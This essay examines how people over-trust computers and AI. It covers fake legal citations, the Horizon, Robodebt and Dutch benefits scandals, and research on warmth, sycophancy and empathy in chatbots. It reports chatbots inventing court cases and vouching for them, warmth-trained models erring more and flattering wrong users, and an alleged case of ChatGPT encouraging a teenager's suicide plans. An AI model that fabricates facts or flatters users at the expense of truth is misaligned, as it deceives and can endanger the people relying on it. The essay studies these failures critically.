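Checking takes time too. A check is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost *c*. If a missed error does harm *L*, this means:

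*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Under the condition, it is reasonable to accept a chatbot's suggestion for dinner without checking it, because the suggestion is probably fine and a bad meal does little harm. It is also reasonable to skip a check that would catch almost nothing, such as a layperson rereading a technical report she doesn't understand. She might do better to pay an expert, who would cost more but catch more mistakes. Complacency is unreasonable when a mistake would do serious harm and the user could easily find it.

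### Invented cases in court

Lawyers who cite court decisions invented by a chatbot are the clearest example of people taking a risk that isn't worth the effort it saves. The first widely publicised case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* dates to June 2023. A lawyer in New York filed a brief citing fictitious decisions supplied by ChatGPT. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it had answered yes. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

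A legal database would have shown within minutes that the cited decisions did not exist. Suppose a chatbot invents only 1 citation in 100, looking one up costs $10 of a lawyer's time, and filing a fake costs $5,000. If the search always exposes a fake, each check prevents an expected loss of $50, five times its cost. This estimate leaves out the harm to the client, whose case may depend on the brief.

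Programmer Simon Willison thought publicity about the case would warn other professionals. As Willison (2025) admitted two years later, this was naive. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material, and its count has risen quickly:

| Date | Cases listed |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| June 2026 | 1,545 |
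| October 2026 | 2,184 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the June figure from TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Vaquill, a software vendor, reports the latest count, which includes 1,492 cases in the United States.

The database does not show what share of lawyers make this mistake. It includes people who represent themselves, so an analysis on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society had to exclude them to study lawyers. The growth may also come from more people using AI and from judges and opponents looking harder for fakes. But the database can include only fakes that somebody noticed and a court wrote about, so the true number is probably higher.

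Companies that sell legal research tools have tried to prevent invented citations by having the model search real documents before it writes, but this helps only partly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools still produced false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better. But a lawyer who trusts a specialist tool more than ChatGPT may also check it less, and a misdescribed real case is harder to spot than an invented one.

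Courts have begun to require a check that lawyers may skip when they trust an AI tool. UNC Law Library mentions a new rule requiring lawyers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The rule helps because it applies even when a lawyer believes the tool and doesn't suspect an error, but a lawyer could still sign the statement without looking anything up.

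### Stating how sure the system is

If people overestimate how confident machines are, designers could display how likely each answer is to be right. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* with 184 people solving logic puzzles. Well-calibrated confidence scores, which match how often the system is right, improved the accuracy of people's decisions by about 20%. *Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that showing the AI's confidence improved people's performance, although some participants did not know whether to believe the scores.

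Telling people whether an AI system is high- or low-confidence may be least useful to those who most need help. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment on national security decisions in which the researchers described an AI system in one of these two ways. Participants who had done best in practice rounds changed their answers about 20% of the time for the high-confidence system and 16% for the low-confidence one. Those who had done badly changed their answers at about the same rate under either description.

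A confidence score helps only if it is accurate. A language model may invent a court case and give it a confidence score of 95%, and the precise number could make the invention more convincing. Developers need to test the scores against known answers to the kind of question users will ask.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

Designers can also make users commit to an answer before they see the machine's. If the two answers differ, the user learns that at least one is wrong and has a reason to look again. If she sees the machine's answer first, she may never notice that she would have answered differently.

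Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this approach in 2021, along with others that make people think before accepting AI advice. People followed wrong advice less often than when they received the advice with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. *Engaging with AI* found a similar problem when the system asked users questions. They became more engaged but trusted the system less. A company that wants satisfied customers may therefore drop a design that protects them.

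Less trust can be an improvement, since someone who trusts a bad system should trust it less. But the approach also takes time on every question, including the many that the machine gets right. It suits a radiologist, who can form her own view of a scan, better than a patient who has no view to record.

### Paying people to be right

Financial incentives make people only somewhat more careful. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither paid nor deducted anything for declined questions. With these payments, a participant should answer only if she is more than 50% sure.

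In experiment 2, the payments raised correct answers among people with AI from 10% to 17%, but these participants still declined only 2% of the questions. At those rates, someone with AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, and someone without AI would lose about 8 cents. Both would have done better to decline every question. In experiment 3, the researchers reminded participants of the payments before each question. People with AI declined 8% of the questions and got 16% right, while people without AI declined 41% and got 27% right.

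Shaw and Nave found a larger effect when they combined money with feedback. They paid 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance to win $20, and told participants immediately whether each answer was right. People who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 42% of the time, up from 20%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

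People given payments and feedback still accepted most of the wrong answers. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, they solved 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot. Shaw and Nave introduced the payments and feedback together, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributed. Few workers get such feedback. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and the office worker with the contract may never find out.

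Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Training people and adding a second person have also helped less than hoped. In a study of solo performers and two-person crews, Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong directions) but not omission errors (missing problems the system didn't flag). A warning can make people question a recommendation they see, but it is harder to question the absence of an alarm. Crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

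### Keeping score

A user could get some of the missing feedback by thoroughly checking a random sample of answers, including those that seem obviously right. Because she picks them at random, the share of errors in her sample is a fair estimate of the system's error rate, however carelessly she checks the rest.

Suppose a user checks 50 of 1,000 answers from an AI system and catches every error in those 50. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, she has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one mistake. But if it is wrong 1% of the time, she has a 61% chance of finding none, so she can't tell from a clean sample of 50 whether the system errs once in 100 answers or once in 10,000. This check may be good enough for film trivia, but a lawyer would still have to look up every case she cites.

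## When institutions assume the computer is right

A user can learn how often a system errs by checking a sample of its answers. People accused based on a computer record can rarely do this, because the institution accusing them controls the system and the records of its faults. If the institution presumes the output is correct, the accused have to prove a fault they can't inspect. The institution may also count each failed complaint as evidence that the system works. The British Post Office did this for years with its accounting software, Horizon.

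### The Horizon case

Subpostmasters, who are self-employed, run most British post offices. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu operated. Horizon used the transactions recorded at a branch to calculate how much cash should be there. If the subpostmaster counted less, the branch had a shortfall. The cause could be theft, a mistake at the counter or a fault in Horizon.

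Some faults created false shortfalls. In one, named after the Scottish town of Dalmellington, the screen froze while a user was confirming a cash delivery. Each further press of enter recorded the delivery again, and the branch soon appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office denied for years.

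The contract made subpostmasters repay losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office pursued them for shortfalls that nobody had explained. Many who rang the helpline were told that no other branch was having trouble. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a theft charge. Its lawyers had refused to accept a plea that blamed the computer.

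The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so the organisation claiming the money also investigated the loss and decided whom to charge. It also brought civil claims, and in 2005 it sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £26,000. He had no lawyer at the trial, and in 2007 the judge held that he had to show the accounts were wrong. He lost, and legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

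In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer then wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would deter other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". He treated her conviction as an answer to complaints that nobody had yet investigated.

The faults became hard to deny only when 555 subpostmasters sued together. In 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament overturned convictions by statute, an unusual step. According to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’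 redress system* (2026), 611 convictions have been quashed under that Act.

In July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of findings from the public inquiry into the Post Office scandal. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 people had been prosecuted and convicted. Williams saw a "real possibility" that the scandal had contributed to 13 suicides. According to City AM, about 236 people went to prison, and only 50 to 60 of those prosecuted were not convicted. An outsider might have taken a conviction rate of about 95% as a sign that the Post Office was usually right.

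Williams concluded that Fujitsu employees knew Horizon had bugs, and that senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that it could make errors. Yet they maintained the fiction that its data was accurate. This volume dealt mainly with harm and compensation. At the end of 2025, a more substantial report was still to come, according to Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025).

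Neither compensation nor the criminal investigation is complete. The Justice Gap reports that claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest by May 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. The police hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028 but said this could be delayed by up to five years without more money.

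### How 99.9% accuracy can mislead

Even a system with far fewer faults could lead to many false accusations. Suppose a post office network has 10,000 branches, and its software gets 99.9% of their monthly accounts right but creates a false shortfall in the other 0.1%. The branches produce 120,000 monthly accounts a year, so about 120 would show a false shortfall. An honest subpostmaster who stays for ten years (120 months) would have an 11% chance (1 − 0.999¹²⁰) of facing at least one.

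A juror who hears that the system is 99.9% accurate may conclude that the defendant has only a 0.1% chance of being innocent. This confuses how often honest branches show a shortfall with how often a shortfall comes from an honest branch. If the system reports 120 false shortfalls a year and thefts cause another 60, two-thirds of all shortfalls are false.

An organisation that counts only proven faults will overrate its software, much as a user overrates a chatbot when she misses its errors. If all 120 honest subpostmasters complain but only two can show what went wrong, the software looks 99.998% accurate. Managers can quote that figure to the next person who complains, who will then find it even harder to persuade anyone.

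Handling each complaint separately also hides the best evidence, which is the similarity between complaints. One subpostmaster's report of a frozen screen proves little, but similar reports from dozens of people who have never met would be hard to explain as theft. The subpostmasters could not see each other's complaints, but the Post Office and Fujitsu could have compared them.

### The presumption in English law

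English law made the Post Office's position easier to defend. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains how the law changed. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer-produced document had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. They also had to show there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

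Defendants can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. The prosecution then has to prove that it was working. Showing a possible fault can be hard, because the system's owner usually holds any evidence of one. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

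The presumption does not explain every wrongful conviction. Hamilton pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against her. Section 69 might not have protected the others either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective could vouch for a shop's tills without being a computer expert. The Post Office could have called someone with far more expertise, and a Fujitsu engineer did testify against Misra. But a witness's formal assurance that the system worked would have been of little use if the witness left out the known faults.

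### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It proposed limiting any reform to software-generated evidence, including AI output, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages. It had not published a response by September 2026.

Members of the House of Lords tried to move faster. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, Parallel Parliament reports. In March she offered a milder version, which would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if no reasonable challenge was possible, or if they were reasonably satisfied it was reliable. The opposition agreed that the presumption should end, according to Westminster Brief. But the minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments.

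In May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026 at 1.30 p.m* (2026), describe the draft as promoting compliance with two existing provisions on hearsay, one of which requires proof that the information people entered into a machine was accurate. The draft would not have helped much against a fault like Dalmellington's, which lay in the software. The committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the rules on hearsay. The presumption therefore appears to have remained in force in late 2026.

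There is a practical case for keeping some presumption that computers work. Computer evidence appears in a huge number of prosecutions, including routine driving cases, and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove every time that the computer worked. But Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, had already pointed out in the March debate that other countries manage with stricter rules. According to Parallel Parliament, he cited a letter from the minister saying that in France digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols.

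A narrower rule could avoid most of the cost. It would require anyone relying on a system to hand over its list of known faults and any similar complaints. They would not have to prove that the system worked unless these raised a real doubt. The barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists recommended a similar approach to the Ministry of Justice in 2020. Such a rule would have given Misra's lawyers something to question the engineer about, though it would still have depended on the Post Office disclosing its records honestly.

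### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did harm while working as designed, whereas Horizon's false shortfalls came from software that malfunctioned. Robodebt divided the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what people on benefits had declared.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government told people in her position to disprove the resulting debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

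Robodebt unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might be unlawful, and a royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". Staff had previously made more enquiries before raising a debt, so the case gives some support to having a human check a machine's output.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to pick out risky applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality, and how the officials who checked the applications it picked out received no explanation for the scores. But the authority also targeted families without the model, for example by investigating everyone who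 used a particular childcare agency. Its officials reclaimed a full year's benefit over small mistakes, and the highest administrative court accepted this practice as lawful until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

| Case | What the software did | What officials chose |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Showed shortfalls that did not exist | To demand the money, prosecute and withhold known faults |
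| Robodebt | Averaged income as instructed | To treat the average as proof and make people disprove it |
| Dutch benefits | Ranked applications by risk | To use nationality and reclaim whole sums over small mistakes |

Better software would have spared many subpostmasters, but it would not have helped the Australians, because a program without bugs would have calculated the same false debts. Even if the Dutch model had picked applications at random, the families it picked would still have faced ruin over a missing signature.

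### What carries over to AI

The institutions that used Horizon and Robodebt made people disprove accusations based on the software's output, and an agency can just as easily do the same with an AI system. But both were conventional software, in which programmers write the rules themselves, so they are not evidence of how often AI systems err.

Whether a computer was "operating properly" is a poor legal test for AI. Engineers could in principle trace a false shortfall in Horizon to a fault and repair it. A face-recognition model that wrongly matches one person in 1,000 may have no such fault, and can be operating properly even when it names the wrong person. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in the justice system, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated for systems whose outputs are probabilities. A court would need to know how often the system errs in cases like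 the defendant's.

AI may also affect which evidence reaches the defence. Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that could undermine their case, and the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* describes plans for police to use AI to review and summarise case material. Police need the help because an average fraud case now involves over four million documents. But Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* points out that a document that helps the defence may look harmless out of context, and that lawyers may be unable to examine how a private company's system ranked it. In the Horizon cases, people held back records that would have helped defendants. An AI system could leave out a similar record without anyone intending it, and the defendant might never know the record existed.

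### Infallibility and self-correction

The historian Yuval Noah Harari offers a general explanation of such failures in *Nexus* (2024). He argues that all human institutions make mistakes, so they need ways to find and correct them. An institution that claims to be infallible can't do this well, because admitting a mistake would undermine its authority. He contrasts the Catholic Church, which has found it hard to admit that its core teachings were wrong, with science, where researchers can build careers by exposing their predecessors' mistakes.

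Harari also thinks that the search for an infallible source tends to give power to the people who control that source. Believers hoped that a holy book would free them from human error, but people had to choose and interpret its texts. He fears that people will treat AI as another infallible source, one that can interpret itself.

Horizon fits the first part of his argument well. The Post Office's cases depended on Horizon's reliability, so admitting a serious fault at one trial could have reopened hundreds of others. But the Post Office mostly called Horizon "robust" rather than perfect, and Fujitsu did repair some bugs. The repairs improved later accounts but didn't lead anyone to reconsider earlier accusations, so the harm the software had already done went uncorrected.

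Harari acknowledges that self-correction has drawbacks too. A court that reopened every case on request would never finish one, and some systems have proved reliable enough to be presumed to work. Whether that presumption is reasonable depends on whether the institution would find out if the system stopped working. The Post Office had little chance of finding out while it treated complaints as excuses.

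These scandals are poor evidence for the always-human rule. Human investigators, prosecutors, juries and judges handled the Horizon cases, including the charging and sentencing, so a law requiring a human in the loop would have changed nothing. Several of those people were also available to answer for the harm, so there was hardly a responsibility gap.

Courts have deferred to human experts in the same way. In 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons after a distinguished paediatrician testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had multiplied the odds of each death as if the two were independent, although brothers share genes and a home. The Court of Appeal freed her in 2003, after it emerged that a pathologist had not disclosed test results that might have suggested a natural death.

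## Why a kind manner earns trust, and when it misleads

The Post Office treated Horizon as accurate, but nobody thought the software cared about subpostmasters. People who confide in a chatbot may believe it is both accurate and on their side. The second belief needs separate evidence, which a kind manner seems to provide.

### Reliance and trust

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". Relying on something means expecting it to work, as a driver relies on her brakes. Trusting someone also means counting on their goodwill towards you. Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits, not his goodwill.

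Trust also makes people vulnerable. A mother who leaves her child with a friend gives the friend power over someone she cares about and doesn't watch how the friend uses it. If she checked every few minutes, she would hardly be trusting the friend.

Trust may involve more than counting on goodwill. The philosopher Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster counts on his victims' goodwill without trusting them. Baier's distinction still shows that evidence of goodwill is not evidence of accuracy. An affectionate grandmother may be wrong about antibiotics, and a navigation app can give accurate directions without having any goodwill toward the driver.

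A chatbot may have no goodwill for a user to rely on. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, hold that AI cannot share anyone's feelings and has no genuine motive to relieve suffering. A user could still trust the people who built the chatbot to care more about her interests than about how long she spends using it. She would then need evidence about the company, and the chatbot's tone provides very little.

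### What a warm tone is evidence of

Among people, warmth is a reasonable clue to goodwill. A doctor who doesn't care about a worried patient is less likely to give up part of her evening to reassure him. But a language model needs no more computation to write a warm sentence than a cold one, and its developers can train it to be warm to everybody.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a warm tone should change someone's confidence in an answer:

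new odds = old odds × (chance of warmth if right ÷ chance of warmth if wrong)

Suppose a patient thinks her doctor is 80% likely to be right, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the doctor is warm in 60% of the cases she gets right and 30% of those she gets wrong, perhaps because rushing makes her both brusque and more error-prone, her warmth doubles the odds to 8 to 1. The patient should now be 89% confident. But if she also starts at 80% with a chatbot that is warm in 95% of both its right and wrong answers, its warmth should leave her at 80%.

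The same reasoning applies to goodwill. A company has a reason to build a friendly chatbot whether it wants to help its users or only keep them talking.

### Training models to be warmer

Warmth can even be a reason to trust a model less. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer and measured how often they then gave wrong answers. The models ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

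The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They told GPT-4o to make the replies sound as if they came from the user's closest and most supportive friend, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They then trained each model on the rewritten replies.

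The researchers tested the models on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points to the error rate on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on questions without added remarks was 7.4. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026), most models label the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

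The difference between warm and original models depended on what else the user said. These figures come from separate analyses, so small differences between them mean little:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
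| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a direct, concise and unemotional "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

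These results show that a chatbot's warmth can be evidence of lower accuracy. Suppose a user has an equal chance of getting a neutral model that is wrong 20% of the time or a warm version that is wrong 27% of the time. She should expect an error rate of 23.5% at first, then raise her estimate to 27% if the chatbot greets her warmly. The results do not show that every friendly chatbot is less accurate, because companies may use more careful training that also rewards accuracy, and developers have since released newer models than the five tested.

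### Agreement that feels like support

Warm models also agreed more often with users who were wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of truth or good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models for it, using requests for general advice, descriptions of harmful actions such as forging a supervisor's signature, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

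The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which seems to be an average gap in percentage points. The researchers picked only Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate for those posts was zero, while the models approved in 51% of cases. The humans on Reddit were also strangers with no friendship to protect, and the posters' own friends might have approved more often.

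Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

People who received approval felt 25% to 62% more in the right, depending on the experiment, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproval.

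The flattered participants also rated the replies as better and said they were more likely to use the AI again. Their trust in the AI's ability and integrity was 6% to 9% higher. Flattery seems to have convinced people that the AI was honest as well as competent, and trust in its integrity is close to trust in Baier's sense. Participants often described a chatbot that merely repeated their views as "objective" or "fair".

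A friendlier, more human style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The approval itself influenced them. So a warm tone may do harm mainly because warm models agree more, and a model that flatters in a cold tone could do about as much damage.

Because the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, they can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them sorry. They also measured what people said they would do about a conflict rather than what they actually did.

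A flatterer's agreement is weak evidence that someone was right. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that she was right. If a chatbot approves in 85% of cases where the user was right and 51% where she was wrong, then by Bayes' rule its approval should raise her confidence only to about 62%. If a blunt friend approves in 85% of cases where she was right and 10% where she was wrong, the friend's approval should raise it to 89%.

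### How user approval can train flattery

Developers often improve a model by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a second model to score answers, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. If people like being flattered, flattering answers will score well.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose people pick a flattering answer over an honest one 55% of the time. In the standard method, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and a number called β sets the size of the penalty. In theory, the training ends with:

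new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(score difference ÷ β)

If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the new odds of flattery are *e*² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. The model now flatters 88% of the time, although people preferred flattery only 55% of the time. Real training may stop well before reaching this level.

Cheng and colleagues think this kind of training has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they did not train a model to test this. Some evidence came in 2023 from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest another possible cause. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model may learn from their writing that kindness and inaccuracy go together.

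### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI found the problem in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within about a week of releasing it. The company described the updated model as "overly supportive but disingenuous" (quoted in Lawdragon, 2026).

OpenAI explained that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but small trials with users had gone well and the company released it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and relied partly on users' approval to detect problems, even though sycophancy increases approval.

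### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. In August, his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the family, alleges that ChatGPT validated and encouraged Adam's plans and helped him with them. According to Fortune (2025), the suit also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement before his safety.

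OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and encourage the user in the next. Cause is harder to establish because nobody can observe what he would have done without ChatGPT. The case was still in progress in March 2026, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. In April, a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two other deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

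### What OpenAI has measured and changed

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) mentions better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. OpenAI also admitted in the post that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls the following month.

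The company now publishes some measurements too. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in tests designed to provoke them. In October it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With over 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be more than a million people a week. It also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version.

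These are OpenAI's own tests, and a good score on them may not carry over to a conversation that lasts for months. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep some of the warmth. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost something like a friend, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days.

### Empathy with the source hidden or named

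Researchers can separate the effect of a chatbot's words from the effect of knowing that a chatbot wrote them. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, showed 1,454 people a medical question from an online forum and one answer. A physician had written some of the answers and ChatGPT the others. The researchers told each participant that the author was a physician or a chatbot, whether or not this was true. Participants rated the empathy of the answers from 1 to 5:

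| Real author | Participants believed a physician wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's words raised the rating by about 1 point, regardless of who people thought had written them. Believing that a physician was the author raised it by about 0.3. Ratings of trust and quality followed the same pattern. The physicians were answering strangers on a public forum, and independent readers who didn't know who had written each answer found the physicians' answers much more hurried than ChatGPT's. Physicians with more time might have done better.

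Lower empathy ratings for a supposed chatbot need not be prejudice, even though the words were the same, because the author's identity is relevant to whether anyone cared. A doctor who writes a kind message has given some attention to a stranger's worry, so on Baier's account it is reasonable to see less empathy in the message after learning that no person wrote it. Participants also gave the same medical information a lower quality rating, which is harder to justify unless they had evidence that chatbots get such questions wrong more often than doctors.

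The highest rating in the table went to chatbot answers attributed to a physician, so participants credited a physician with care that no physician had taken. A doctor who sends a chatbot's message under her own name could create the same false impression.

Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues confirmed the effect of the label in nine studies with over 6,000 participants, described in Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). People found identical messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. A message attributed to a human also seemed less empathic to people who suspected that AI had helped to write it.

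In four studies, Wenger and colleagues let participants choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI. People preferred a human, but those who chose AI rated its replies as better and said they felt more heard. They may have liked AI more to begin with, so the ratings don't show that everyone else chose badly. Some people may also want sympathy from a human even if it is clumsier.

### Moral advice

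Knowledge at Wharton describes similar experiments with ethical advice, based on "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In the first, online participants who did not know the sources preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's 59.6% of the time. A panel that included clergy and ethics professors could not tell which was more useful.

A second experiment divided nearly 650 people into three groups. Among those who chose between a human and a computer without seeing any advice, 72% did not want the computer. Among those who saw both answers and were told who wrote each one, 53% preferred the human, compared with 46% of those who saw the answers without that information. Reading the advice therefore made more difference (19 points) than hiding who wrote it (7 points). The initial reluctance was mostly a guess about quality that participants abandoned when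 they read the answers. However, advice that people find useful may still be wrong. The researchers had also given GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing so it could match his style.

Labelling advice as AI-written also does little to reduce its influence. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle as promised or to a stranger for $100 more. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but some participants thought a philosopher had written it. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, yet the advice moved both groups by about the same amount.

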